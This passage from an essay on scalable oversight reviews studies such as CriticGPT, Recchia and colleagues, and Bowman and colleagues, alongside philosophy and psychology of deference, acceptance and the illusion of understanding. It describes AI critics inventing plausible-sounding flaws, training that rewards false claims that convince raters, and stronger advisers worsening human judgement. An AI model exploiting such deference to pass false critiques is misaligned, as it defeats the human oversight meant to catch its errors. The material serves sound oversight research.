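McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that a first human rater had called "flawless". Where it reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, they said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered their rating. When a second rater reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. In the abstract, McAleese and colleagues describe this result as CriticGPT identifying "hundreds of errors", again counting endorsed critiques as flaws found.

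At least part of the gap between 6% and 24% could come from the choice of cases. The 6% is for "flawless" answers in general, while the 24% is only for those in which CriticGPT reported a problem, which were probably worse to begin with. How much this matters depends on how many answers CriticGPT flagged, which the researchers don't report. If it flagged a quarter of them, including every answer that a second rater would have marked down anyway, an unaided rater would have marked down 6%/0.25, or 24%, of the flagged answers, and reading the critiques would have made no difference. If it flagged half, an unaided rater would have marked down at most 12% of the flagged answers.

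This kind of selection is useful because it sends reviewers to the answers that most need review, but it would work just as well if nobody read the critiques.

Deference could also have contributed. The contractors clearly didn't always defer, since they did not substantially lower their rating in the other 76% of cases. But a modest amount of deference would be enough to produce a 24% acceptance rate, which is not much higher than the 20% rate at which people in Berger and colleagues' data adopted wrong advice.

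The contractors must also have recognised some real problems that the first rater had missed. That is very likely, given how well CriticGPT did on planted bugs, but the two published percentages don't show how often it happened. Two more measurements would help:

| Answers | Critique shown | Share marked down |
|---|---|---|
| All "flawless" answers | none | 6% |
| "Flawless" answers that the critic flagged | none | *a* |
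| "Flawless" answers that the critic flagged | the critic's own | 24% |
| Answers known to be sound | a false one in the critic's style | *b* |

The difference between *a* and 6% would be the effect of selection, and the difference between 24% and *a* would be the effect of showing the critique. The second effect would include both real help and deference. If *b* were close to zero, deference could explain little of that effect, but if *b* were around 20%, deference could explain most of it.

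### Scoring people's own verdicts

Both teams also compared people's verdicts with an independent standard, and neither found a clear gain from AI critiques. Saunders and colleagues first asked evaluators to compare several answers, and used the combined judgement of five unaided people as the standard. Human critiques made evaluators more accurate, but the model's critiques gave only a small improvement that could have been noise. The team dropped the task because it needed far more labelling.

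McAleese and colleagues used pairs of solutions to hard programming problems, where one passed a set of tests and the other failed. Contractors saw a critique of each solution and had twenty minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. The critiques did not help significantly, probably because the critic was too weak to spot the bugs. The team had sampled ChatGPT many times to get solutions this hard to tell apart, but took only one critique of each.

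Although it was disappointing, this design is the hardest to pass by simply agreeing with the critiques. A reviewer who accepts both critiques still doesn't know which program works, so she has to work out which objection is fatal.

| What the researchers scored | Result for someone who accepts every AI critique unread |
|---|---|
| Critiques listed per summary (Saunders and colleagues) | up to 8, against a real average below 2 |
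| Intended flaw listed (Saunders and colleagues) | as often as the AI's critiques include it |
| Planted issues in a pre-filled review (Tufano and colleagues) | 42% with GPT-4's review, 100% with the complete one |
| "Flawless" answers marked down (McAleese and colleagues) | every flagged answer |
| Correct program chosen from a pair (McAleese and colleagues) | about 50%, by guessing |

Many later studies scored verdicts too, and they found a good deal of deference. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed earlier work that seemed to show a benefit from a simple form of AI assistance. They concluded that people had probably answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the AI when they didn't. That strategy provides no oversight on questions people can't answer.

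*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) covers 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. People adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Explanations don't necessarily help. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who saw an AI's judgement, evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. Showing them two opposing judgements seemed to reduce the problem, much as showing reviewers critiques of both programs keeps them from simply agreeing.

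A few studies have collected more than a verdict. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people wrote critiques of answers, and then critiques of those critiques, citing evidence and naming specific errors. These texts would have been useful for judging comprehension, but the researchers measured accuracy on the final answer. The annotators in *Counsel* (2026) judged separately whether an AI had located an error correctly and whether its critique was accurate, but they were still agreeing or disagreeing with an AI's account. They also saw only cases in which an AI had flagged something.

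*To Err Is Human* (2025) used both kinds of measure on an AI that looks for mistakes in published papers. Human reviewers confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes the AI reported, or 83%, and the AI found 60% of 90 mistakes that the researchers had planted. The first figure depends on the reviewers' judgement and the second doesn't, but both measure the AI's performance rather than the reviewers'.

To score evaluators on whether they found the flaw itself, researchers need material whose errors are already known, such as the expert-annotated solutions in *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026). *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) comes closer to such a test than most studies. A court can issue a default judgment when a defendant never responds, but a reviewer has to check that the case meets each legal requirement. The researchers scored every requirement separately.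 Reviewers with an AI assistant generally did better than unaided reviewers or the assistant alone. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, though they followed some wrong recommendations on points that unaided reviewers got right. A reviewer who rejects a wrong recommendation on a requirement has at least located the problem, but one who accepts a correct recommendation gets the same score whether she checked the requirement or took the assistant's word for it.

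## Deferring to a critic that seems to know more

Evaluators are most likely to take a critic's word when they cannot check its reason. Most reviewers could not check the reason CriticGPT gave in its comment about the name of an encryption library. A reviewer who doesn't know the Python packages involved can still look for signs that the critic is competent. He may remember that its last ten comments were good, and he can see that this one is well written, sounds confident, and names a specific line and danger. He can do all this in a few seconds before ticking "valid".

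A critic's track record is good evidence of its reliability if someone able to judge its earlier comments has checked them. Detail, fluency and confidence are much weaker evidence. The comment about the library sounded expert too, but it was probably invented.

### Why deferring can be rational

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, defends people who believe experts they cannot check. His layman could not do the research behind the expert's claim, cannot assess the evidence for it, and may not even understand that evidence. Hardwig argues that the layman's belief is still rational if he has good reason to think that the expert has done the research. Life is too short to check everything, and someone who tried would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Hardwig himself believes relativity physics, though he struggled with first-year calculus. Specialists also rely on each other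 within their own fields. One of his examples is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

He goes further and says that a layman who thinks of an objection should let the expert decide whether it is any good. An evaluator who treated a critic this way would drop her doubts whenever it produced an answer to them.

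None of this gives the layman understanding, and Hardwig doesn't claim it does. He says the layman's reasons show only that the expert "knows what he's talking about", and are not evidence for the claim itself. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* argues instead that a good reason to trust an expert is evidence for what the expert says. That seems right, since a comment from a critic that is right 90% of the time is probably true. But this evidence is the same whatever the comment says, so a reviewer who trusts CriticGPT has as much reason to believe its comment about the library as its comment about the authentication tag. He can't work out from trust alone which of the two is wrong, or why the other is right.

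Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something "vicariously", perhaps without fully understanding it, or only the group of experts and laymen knows it together. On either view, the layman himself does not come to understand the matter.

Two of Hardwig's conditions cause problems when the expert is an AI critic. The first is that a chain of trust has to end with somebody who has the evidence. When a developer trusts an evaluator who trusts the critic, the chain ends with the critic. If the developer hired the evaluator to check whether the critic is right, the chain is circular.

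The second concerns motives. Hardwig allows a layman to refuse to defer if the expert has an interest in the outcome or is not acting in good faith. He thinks such doubts matter more to laymen than to fellow experts, who can test the argument themselves. A similar doubt can arise about an AI critic even if it has no motives, because training like CriticGPT's can reward false claims that convince raters.

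### Irrelevant neuroscience and helium rain

In 2008, Weisberg and colleagues tested how far technical detail can impress people when it adds nothing. They showed people explanations of psychological findings. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to another person's point of view. The bad one just restated the finding, saying that people make more mistakes about what others know than about what they know themselves. Some versions added that brain scans pointed to circuits in the frontal lobe, a detail that explained nothing further.

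*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reports that adding irrelevant neuroscience to bad explanations raised the ratings they got from 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students. It did not raise the ratings from 48 experts, who were also less satisfied with good explanations that contained irrelevant neuroscience.

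Väth and colleagues repeated the test online with 430 people. Participants at every level of expertise rated good explanations above bad ones, but the differences were surprisingly small. The neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise, and it did not help bad explanations significantly more than good ones.

The effect doesn't appear everywhere. Väth and colleagues also had 887 biology and biochemistry students, over many years, rate only the explanations of the finding about known facts. On a scale from −2 to 2, the good explanation averaged 0.83 without the neuroscience and 0.28 with it, while the bad explanation's rating hardly changed. A meta-analysis of 60 experiments found a mild effect overall, which was stronger when people rated how satisfying an explanation was than when they rated how convincing it was. Marking a critique "valid" is closer to rating how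 convincing it is, so irrelevant detail alone probably changes few verdicts. Length may also make a critique more appealing, since *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* found that people were more satisfied with longer explanations.

These experiments didn't use critiques. The nearest equivalent in a critique would be a comment that names a class of vulnerability and describes a library's internals but never says how an attacker would get in.

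People can also rate their own understanding of a phenomenon higher when they hear that scientists understand it. *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* (Sloman and Rabb, 2016) found this by telling people about new natural phenomena without explaining them, including a weather system with helium rain (Brown University, 2016). The ratings were low overall and the effect was small but consistent, and *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture* (Fullerton, Sloman and Chan) reports the same result in China. The effect disappeared when the scientists were keeping their explanation secret. An AI critic's explanation is on the screen, so an evaluator who defers to the critic may not notice how little of the explanation she has grasped.

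### Research that confirms the AI's answer

If people defer only because they are in a hurry, then more time, better incentives and access to other sources should make them defer less. Recchia and colleagues tested this in two studies.

In Study 1, the experiment described earlier, 192 people questioned a model that was right 75% of the time. Before talking to the model, they got 55% of the questions right, barely better than guessing. Talking to it raised the average probability they gave its answer from 53% to 81%. The odds they gave that answer rose about 4.5-fold when it was right and 2.2-fold when it was wrong. They could partly tell right answers from wrong ones, but the wrong answers still gained a lot of support.

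Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, and the other half read none. Reading the arguments made people more cautious. Their odds on the model's answer rose about 2.9-fold, compared with 5-fold in the other group. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69%, but it had not improved significantly more than the other group's. In an exploratory analysis, they were more accurate than the other group when the model was wrong. Telling people about a possible £6 bonus for good questioning strategies made no significant difference.

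In Study 2, people had much more opportunity to check GPT-4's answers. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about twenty minutes researching online without AI. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.

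Some of the tasks were easy to check. One asked which of two sentences in Lojban, an invented language, meant "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The sentences differed by one word, so a reader could check the answer with a dictionary. Questions about surgery or the law of evidence were harder to check, because a reader could find the relevant rule and still not know how it applied.

| Group in Study 2 | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
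|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer | 74% | 4 points |
| GPT-4's answer and suggested research questions | 73% | 6 points |
| No AI (10 people) | 73% | 12 points |

Anyone who copied GPT-4 would have scored 75%, and most people who saw its answers ended up close to that. The ten people without AI had the same average but varied far more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main study, while two others scored 50% and 58%. GPT-4's answers may have helped weak researchers and held back strong ones, but this evidence is only suggestive because the group without AI was tiny and recruited separately.

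When GPT-4 gave a wrong answer, reading it made people more confident that it was right, and researching the question then made them more confident still. Offering the second wave of participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not prevent this. The research still had some value, since by the end people's odds on GPT-4's answer had risen by about twice as large a factor when it was right as when it was wrong.

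The suggested research questions didn't help. They made people less confident in GPT-4 when it was right, but not when it was wrong. For the twelve questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Recchia and colleagues quote participants whose accounts show how this happened. One had researched a legal question and understood parts of it, but came no closer to an answer and so "had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided", which was wrong. Another found nothing that disputed GPT-4's answer and wrongly concluded that it must be correct.

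Finding nothing wrong with an answer is evidence for it, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to expose a wrong answer. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, and a search would expose 20% of its wrong answers and never cast doubt on a right one. Finding nothing should then raise confidence from 75% to 79%. If the search would expose 90% of wrong answers, finding nothing should raise it to 97%. Someone who doesn't know the field can't easily tell which of these searches she has done.

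Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. Some of the rise may instead be reasonable inference from a weak search. Either way, a reviewer who says she looked into the matter and became more certain may not have checked anything that could have proved the AI wrong. Recchia and colleagues caution that the bias may be weaker with expert judges, easier material or stronger methods of oversight.

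### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022), an influential early experiment, found that people who could question an imperfect model answered more questions correctly than either the people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. The result seemed to show that ordinary people could oversee a model just by talking to it.

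A person could get the same result with a much simpler strategy, copying the model whenever she doesn't know the answer. Imagine 100 questions with four options each. She knows the answers to 40 and would get 15 of the others right by guessing, for a total of 55. The model gets 65 right and is equally accurate on the questions she knows and the ones she doesn't. If she answers her 40 and copies the model on the other 60, she gets 40 + 39 = 79 right, more than either would get alone, without evaluating any of the model's answers.

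This advantage disappears as models improve. If a later model gets 95 right, including all 40 that she knows, the same strategy scores 95, which the model would have scored without her.

Recchia and colleagues looked for signs of this strategy in the transcripts from Bowman's experiment and from a replication with a stronger model. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages.

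| Transcripts | Messages when right | Messages when wrong | Change in odds of a correct answer per extra message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, original | 4.5 | 5.6 | −7% |
| Factual questions, replication | 3.6 | 5.8 | −15% |
| Reading comprehension, original | 4.5 | 4.5 | none detected |
| Reading comprehension, replication | 4.4 | 4.6 | none detected |

In the original factual transcripts, people were most accurate when they asked the model nothing, presumably because they already knew the answer. The reading questions were about long stories that people had no time to finish, so they could rarely have known the answers in advance, which fits the lack of any pattern on those questions.

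Harder questions could also explain the result. People probably ask more when a question is hard, and they get hard questions wrong more often. Longer conversations would then be associated with worse answers even if every conversation helped. Researchers would have to compare short and long conversations about the same question to separate the two explanations. Deferring when unsure is a plausible explanation of Bowman's result, but the transcripts don't prove it.

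### Stronger advisers and shared critiques

Deference becomes more dangerous when the adviser is more persuasive. In 2024, Khan and colleagues gave judges a single AI adviser that argued for one answer. According to Recchia and colleagues' summary of the results, judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate.

The drop in accuracy is more informative than the rise in agreement. The advisers argued for the correct answer half the time, so if agreement had risen equally for right and wrong answers, accuracy would not have changed. Accuracy fell, so the stronger advisers must have increased agreement with wrong answers more than with right ones, which means the judges had become worse at telling the two apart. The setting was artificial, since the experimenters assigned half of the advisers the wrong side, and the models are now old. But the result shows that a more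 capable adviser can make people's judgement worse.

A critic can also influence people without giving a verdict. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT write a critique, without a rating, of a paper that a machine learning conference had rejected. Four new researchers read the critique and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6 out of 10. The four original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8.

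Wang and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's detailed list of strengths and weaknesses may have anchored all four ratings near the borderline. The four raters saw no verdict they could have copied, and when ChatGPT later rated the paper from its own critique, it gave an 8. If they deferred to anything, it was ChatGPT's choice of what to discuss. Only two of them opened the paper, and both gave it a 5.

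With only one paper, one critique and four reviewers, the narrow spread could easily be due to chance or to the choice of reviewers, so it can't show that AI critiques generally make reviewers agree. The example still shows how four similar ratings can look like independent judgements when two of the reviewers never looked at the work.

### When deferring gives better verdicts

An obvious objection is that an evaluator who defers to a better critic will reach better verdicts, so it seems perverse to complain that she didn't understand them. Deferring often does improve the verdicts. In Study 1, people who had not seen arguments for both sides deferred more, and their final probabilities were better calibrated, largely because the model was usually right.

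An evaluator who wants to do better than the critic has to catch more of its errors than she introduces by rejecting its right answers. In the notation used earlier, and on questions with two options, she improves on the critic only if

(1 − v)·(1 − F) > v·(1 − H)

Participants in Study 1 rejected about 37.5% of the model's wrong answers and 18% of its right ones. The next table applies those rates to better critics.

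| Critic's right answers out of 100 | Errors the evaluator corrects | Right answers she rejects | Her final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 9 | 13 | 71 |
| 90 | 4 | 16 | 78 |
| 95 | 2 | 17 | 80 |

Real evaluators would probably defer more to a better critic, which would bring their scores closer to the critic's. But an evaluator can improve on a critic that is right 95% of the time only by being more than 19 times as likely to reject its wrong answers as its right ones. People in Study 1 were about twice as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one.

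Experiments on human-AI teams show the same difficulty. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reviewed 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. Recchia and colleagues report that, on average, the teams in these experiments did significantly worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone. When the AI was better than the person, the team typically did worse than the AI. However, the overall deficit did not appear in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone.

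Some human-AI teams do better than either the person or the AI alone. In the reviewed experiments, this happened when people were better at the task than the AI. The reviewers of default judgments described earlier also generally beat their AI assistant. In such cases people's own checking improves the result, whereas people in the used-car experiment gained mainly by agreeing with the AI more often.

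An evaluator who always defers is right exactly as often as the critic, so her accuracy reflects only the critic's ability. That may be fine if the aim is to fix as many bugs as possible, but not if the aim is to find out when the critic is wrong. If the critic began to miss or invent some kind of flaw that she couldn't check, she would go on ticking "valid" and her verdicts would get worse along with the critic's.

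The reviewer can point to the critic's track record, but someone else must have established it by testing the critic on work whose flaws were already known. Those tests may be excellent, as the ones with planted bugs were, but they cover only flaws that people could plant and describe. A good record on those flaws doesn't guarantee that the critic is right about flaws no human reviewer can check.

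## Endorsing a critique without believing it

Evaluators who defer to a critic usually believe what it wrote. But people also tick "valid" on critiques they doubt, like the evaluator who rewrote the "/safedir" line to avoid an argument, and the tick doesn't record what they know. Others believe the critique and tick "valid" without knowing what it means. They may know nothing about the flaw beyond the critic's words.

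### Acceptance and belief

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished belief from acceptance in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), and Alston quotes his definitions in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*. To believe that p is to be disposed, when one thinks about the matter, "normally to feel it true that p and false that not-p". To accept that p is to have or adopt "a policy of deeming ...". Someone who accepts p uses it as a premise for deciding what to do or think in a particular context, whether or not it feels true.

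People can't choose what they believe, but within limits they can choose what to accept. If Alston tried to make himself believe, right now, that Salem is the capital of Massachusetts, he wouldn't know "what button to push". His examples of acceptance include the captain of an American football defence who has to guess the other team's next play. The captain thinks a run up the middle is most likely, so he accepts that it is coming and lines up his players for it, though he is far from sure.

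According to Alston, a person who believes something tends to do six things: say yes when asked whether it is so, feel that it is so when considering it, draw conclusions from it, use it as a premise, act as if it were true, and show surprise if it turns out false. A person who merely accepts it tends to do all of these except have the feeling, though with less confidence. A reviewer who ticks a critique as valid is saying yes when asked whether it is so, which is one of the five signs that belief and acceptance share.

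Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept something in one context and not in another. Paglieri, in *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, quotes Bratman's example of a person planning a building project whose contractors can give only a range of likely costs. To avoid running out of money, the planner assumes that every cost will be at the top of its range, and decides on that basis whether he can afford to do the whole project at once. If somebody offered him a bet on the actual total, he would reason differently and presumably name a lower figure, even though his belief about the cost had not changed.

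Evaluators can have the same kind of reason to endorse a critique they don't believe. On a payments system, a missed security bug may cost far more than an unnecessary rewrite, so a reviewer may sensibly treat every security warning as valid, even those she thinks are probably false. People can also believe something without accepting it. In another of Bratman's examples, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief, someone believes that a ladder is stable but doesn't accept that it is until he has checked it. An evaluator may likewise believe a critique but not mark it as valid until she has run the code.

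Paglieri objects that acceptance adds nothing to the explanation. The planner believes very high costs are unlikely but possible, and he wants to avoid bankruptcy. This belief and goal are enough to explain what he does, and citing them sounds more natural than saying he accepts that costs will soar but doesn't believe it. Paglieri may well be right about the planner. But his account still makes a reviewer's ticks hard to interpret, because if an endorsement comes from a belief combined with a goal, we can't infer the belief without knowing the goal.

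Soter, in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, argues that acceptance is a real psychological process in which people keep a belief from having its usual effects on their reasoning and actions, much as they can hold back an emotional reaction. A lawyer who thinks her client is guilty may accept in the courtroom that he is innocent, but not at brunch with her friends. If Soter is right, an evaluator who endorses a critique she doubts still has those doubts, and a researcher can find them by asking her in a different setting.

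### Going along in public

Social psychologists have studied a similar gap between what people say in front of others and what they think. In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) put 123 male students, one at a time, into groups of about eight. Each group had to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The other members were working with the experimenter, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all named the same wrong line, off by ¾ to 1¾ inches. People who judged the lines alone were right more than 99% of the time. The students, who heard nearly everyone else's answer before giving their own, went along with the error on about 37% of those trials.

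Most of their answers were therefore still correct. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, points out that 95% of participants defied the majority at least once, though textbooks usually mention only the 75% who went along with it at least once.

Students gave wrong answers for different reasons, according to Knowt's study notes, *Studies of Independence and Conformity*. Some trusted the majority over their own eyes. Others knew the majority was wrong but were afraid to stand out. A few claimed that the lines looked the way the majority said. When participants wrote their answers privately, errors fell to 12.5%, so roughly two-thirds of the public errors may have been answers that participants didn't believe.

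That proportion probably doesn't carry over to critiques. Anyone can see which line is longer, so Asch's students had a clear opinion to hide. An evaluator who can't follow a critique has less basis for disagreeing with it, so more of her agreement is likely to be sincere.

In *Compliance, identification, and internalization*, Kelman (1958) distinguished three ways in which people accept influence. In compliance, they go along to gain a reward or avoid a penalty. In identification, they go along to maintain a relationship with a person or group. In internalization, they adopt the view because it fits their own values. Kelman expected compliance to last only while somebody is watching. A rater who ticks "valid" because her supervisor questions every rejection is complying, and she might answer differently if the supervisor couldn't see her answer.

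### When endorsing costs less than rejecting

A rater can end up complying even if nobody puts pressure on her, simply because of how the job works. The figures here are an illustration and not data from any study. Suppose a rater thinks a critique is 40% likely to be valid. Endorsing it takes one click, but rejecting it means writing a justification, which costs her 1 unit of effort. Auditors check 5% of verdicts, and a wrong verdict costs her 10 units if they catch it. Her expected costs are

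Endorse: 0.6 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.30

Reject: 1 + 0.4 × 0.05 × 10 = 1.20

So she endorses a critique that she thinks is more likely false than true. At this audit rate, she would endorse even a critique she knew was false, because she would lose 0.50 on average by endorsing it and 1 by rejecting it.

More generally, let p be the probability she gives to the critique being valid, a the audit rate, L the penalty and e the extra effort of rejecting. Endorsing costs a·L·(1 − p) and rejecting costs e + a·L·p, so she rejects only if

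a·L·(1 − 2p) > e

With p at 0.4, the audit rate has to pass 50% before she rejects.

| Audit rate | Cost of endorsing (p = 0.4) | Cost of rejecting (p = 0.4) | She rejects only if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.30 | 1.20 | never rejects |
| 20% | 1.20 | 1.80 | 25% |
| 50% | 3.00 | 3.00 | 40% |
| 100% | 6.00 | 5.00 | 45% |

An employer who kept the audit rate at 5% would have to raise the penalty above 100 units to get the same result. Asking for a written reason with every verdict would be easier. If both verdicts then took equal effort, the reviewer would reject any critique she thought less than 50% likely to be valid, however rare the audits were. In practice, she could copy the critic's reason when endorsing, so rejecting would probably still take more work. Pre-filled critiques also make endorsing easier than rejecting.

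Audits also work only if the auditor knows the right answer. Suppose the auditor treats the majority's verdict as correct, and the rater is 90% sure that the others have endorsed the critique. Her expected loss is then 0.05 if she endorses it and 1.45 if she rejects it. The other raters face the same expected losses, so they may all endorse a critique that each of them doubts.

These incentives can also ruin a test with planted false critiques. Subtracting F from H measures understanding only if evaluators reject the false critiques they understand. At a 5% audit rate, a rater who understood every critique would still endorse the planted ones. H and F would both be 100%, so the difference would be zero and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the rater understood nothing.

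### Believing what one does not understand

People can sincerely believe a critique without understanding what it says, and *Intuitive and Reflective Beliefs* (Sperber, 1997) explains how. Sperber describes intuitive beliefs as a store of information that people use freely as premises, without considering where it came from. A reflective belief is embedded in another belief that gives a reason to accept it, such as "my teacher, who knows about these things, said so".

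Sperber imagines a girl called Lisa whose science teacher says that there are millions of suns in the universe. Lisa knows "the Sun" only as the name of one object. She trusts her teacher, so she believes that there are millions of "suns", whatever the teacher means by that. She will repeat the sentence and can draw a few conclusions from it, such as that there are many suns. Bob, a boy at Sunday school, understands every word of "the Father, the Son, and the Holy Ghost are one" and has only the vaguest idea of what the sentence means, but Sperber still calls him "a true believer".

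A rater who has never heard of an authentication tag can believe CriticGPT's comment about the encryption program in the same way. She believes the program throws away its "authentication tag", whatever that is, and that this is bad. She can infer that the program needs repair, but not that somebody could alter a message without the recipient noticing. Sperber calls such half-understood contents "semi-propositional" in *Believing Maurice Bloch on doubting, doubting him on believing*. He contrasts them with contents a person understands well enough to know what they presuppose and entail in ordinary situations.

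The main objection is that trusting a speaker should lead you to believe what he said, not merely that he said it. If a railway employee tells you that the last Sunday train to Oxford leaves at 11:45, you believe that it leaves then, and you may soon forget who told you. Sperber agrees about the train, but replies that Lisa can't do the same because she lacks the concept she would need. He adds that using half-understood sentences freely as premises would be risky, since contradictions could slip in unnoticed.

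Gergely's *Opacity tasting with Dan and Maurice* discusses an exchange in which the anthropologist Maurice Bloch argued that half-understood beliefs can be intuitive too. If Bloch is right, a rater could forget that her belief rests on the critic's word, and she would have less reason to treat the belief with caution.

The philosopher François Recanati would describe Lisa differently. His *Deferential Concepts* gives the example of a pupil who asks her teacher whether Cicero's prose is full of "synecdoches". The pupil has only partly mastered the word, but she relies on her teacher for its meaning, so when she uses it, it means what her teacher means by it. On this view, Lisa holds her belief as she holds any other, and it has a definite content, though she doesn't fully know what that content is.

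A borrowed meaning does little to help the borrower think. As Sperber puts it, we can think about some concepts without being able to think with them. Recanati also requires that somebody in the chain has mastered the concept. If an AI critic made up a technical term, possibly nobody has mastered the concept, in which case a rater who relied on the critic for the term's meaning would have had no meaning to borrow.

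The rater's belief is sincere, and it can stay the same when the rater comes to understand the critique. One of Sperber's examples is a student who believes a theorem because her teacher says it is true and later comes to understand the proof. She believed the same theorem all along, so a record of her beliefs would not show when she understood the proof.

### Finding out what an evaluator believes

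The simplest way to find hidden doubts is to ask raters again in private, when neither colleagues nor auditors will see the answer and rejecting takes no extra work. But raters may stick to their first verdict, so it is better to randomly assign half to answer on the record and half in private. If 90% of the first half and 60% of the second endorse a critique, then at least 30% of raters would endorse it publicly but reject it privately, though the comparison doesn't show which ones. Asking people how often they went along is less reliable. According to Knowt's notes, the students who yielded in Asch's experiment greatly underestimated how often they had done so.

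Researchers can also ask for a probability. The rater in the illustration would answer 40%, which contradicts her tick. Recchia and colleagues asked for probabilities in their first study, and people became much more confident in the model's answers after talking to it. This suggests that much of their deference was sincere.

A stated probability is still only an answer on a form, but researchers can make honesty pay. Suppose a rater states a probability q and loses (1 − q)² points if the critique proves valid, or q² points if it proves false. If she really thinks the probability is p, her expected loss is

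p·(1 − q)² + (1 − p)·q² = (q − p)² + p·(1 − p)

The reviewer's expected loss is smallest when the probability she reports, q, equals the probability she believes, p. If p is 0.4, she expects to lose 0.24 points by saying 40% and 0.49 by saying 90%. The researcher must eventually know whether the critique was valid, so this scoring works best with reference flaws and planted false critiques.

A bet can also measure how strongly a rater believes a critique. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, standard theories equate a person's degree of belief in a claim with the most she would pay for a bet that returns 1 unit if the claim is true. On this view, a rater who is 40% confident that the critique is valid would pay up to 40 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is. Someone who dislikes risk would pay less, so a better test is to let her choose between that ticket and one that pays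 $1 if a coin lands heads. If she chooses the coin ticket, she thinks the critique is less than 50% likely to be valid.

However, someone can be very confident of something without believing it. The encyclopedia's example is someone with a ticket in a fair lottery who is 99.99% confident of losing but still regards the outcome as an open question. She may not believe that she will lose, although she does believe things she is less confident of, such as that her son is at school.

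Reviewers' later behaviour is also evidence of whether they believed a critique, because people carry their beliefs from one context to the next. A reviewer who believes that startswith() is insecure should avoid it in her own code and object to it in the next program, even if no critic has commented on it. If she does neither, she may have endorsed the critique only to get through that day's work. She may also have failed to recognise the flaw. To make that less likely, the later program should repeat the flaw almost exactly, because a disguised version would test whether she understood it.

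Consistent behaviour doesn't prove belief, since some people accept a claim as a general policy without believing it. Alston describes a philosopher who accepts that we have a particular kind of free will. She announces this as her position, defends it against objections and draws conclusions from it, but has too many doubts to believe it outright.

The rater who has never heard of an authentication tag would pass all of these checks. She would call the critique valid in private, give it a probability of 95%, bet on it over a coin flip, and object to the next program if she saw it discard something called a tag. The rater who said 40% may understand the critique she rated much better, because she may have followed its argument closely enough to find the gap.

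## Feeling that one has understood

If an evaluator says in private, with no reason to lie, that she understood a critique completely, a researcher learns only her perceived understanding, which is how well she feels she understood it. People often misjudge how well they understand something, and they misjudge it badly when the question is how it works or why it fails, which is what a critique has to explain.

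### Explaining a zipper

The best-known evidence comes from experiments that the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil published in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. Participants learnt to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Then they rated their understanding again.

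People rated their understanding of the items lower after trying to explain them. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. The drop was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Warning people about the test made the drop smaller, but it was still significant, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Skeptophilia's blog post *The illusion of understanding* (2015). Later researchers found the illusion in experts as well as novices, so hiring experienced evaluators may not remove it.

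One likely cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks "How does this work?" She wants instructions, not an account of short-range radio waves. People asked about a mechanism may instead answer the easier question about use, and they rate their understanding lower when the wording makes clear that the question is about the mechanism.

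When a critique recommends a fix, an evaluator can also mistake knowing the fix for understanding the bug. After reading CriticGPT's comment on the "/safedir" function, she knows to replace startswith() with commonpath(). She may feel that she understands the bug, although she couldn't name a path that gets past the check.

Rozenblit and Keil's participants first rated their understanding before anyone had explained anything to them. An evaluator has just read an explanation, and may therefore overestimate their understanding even more. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* suggests that learners are particularly prone to this when someone explains something to them, because they assume that if they grasp what happens, they also understand the mechanism behind it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may feel they know whatever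 they can easily get from a search engine or an AI, and that belief in an authority can make a shallow explanation seem deep.

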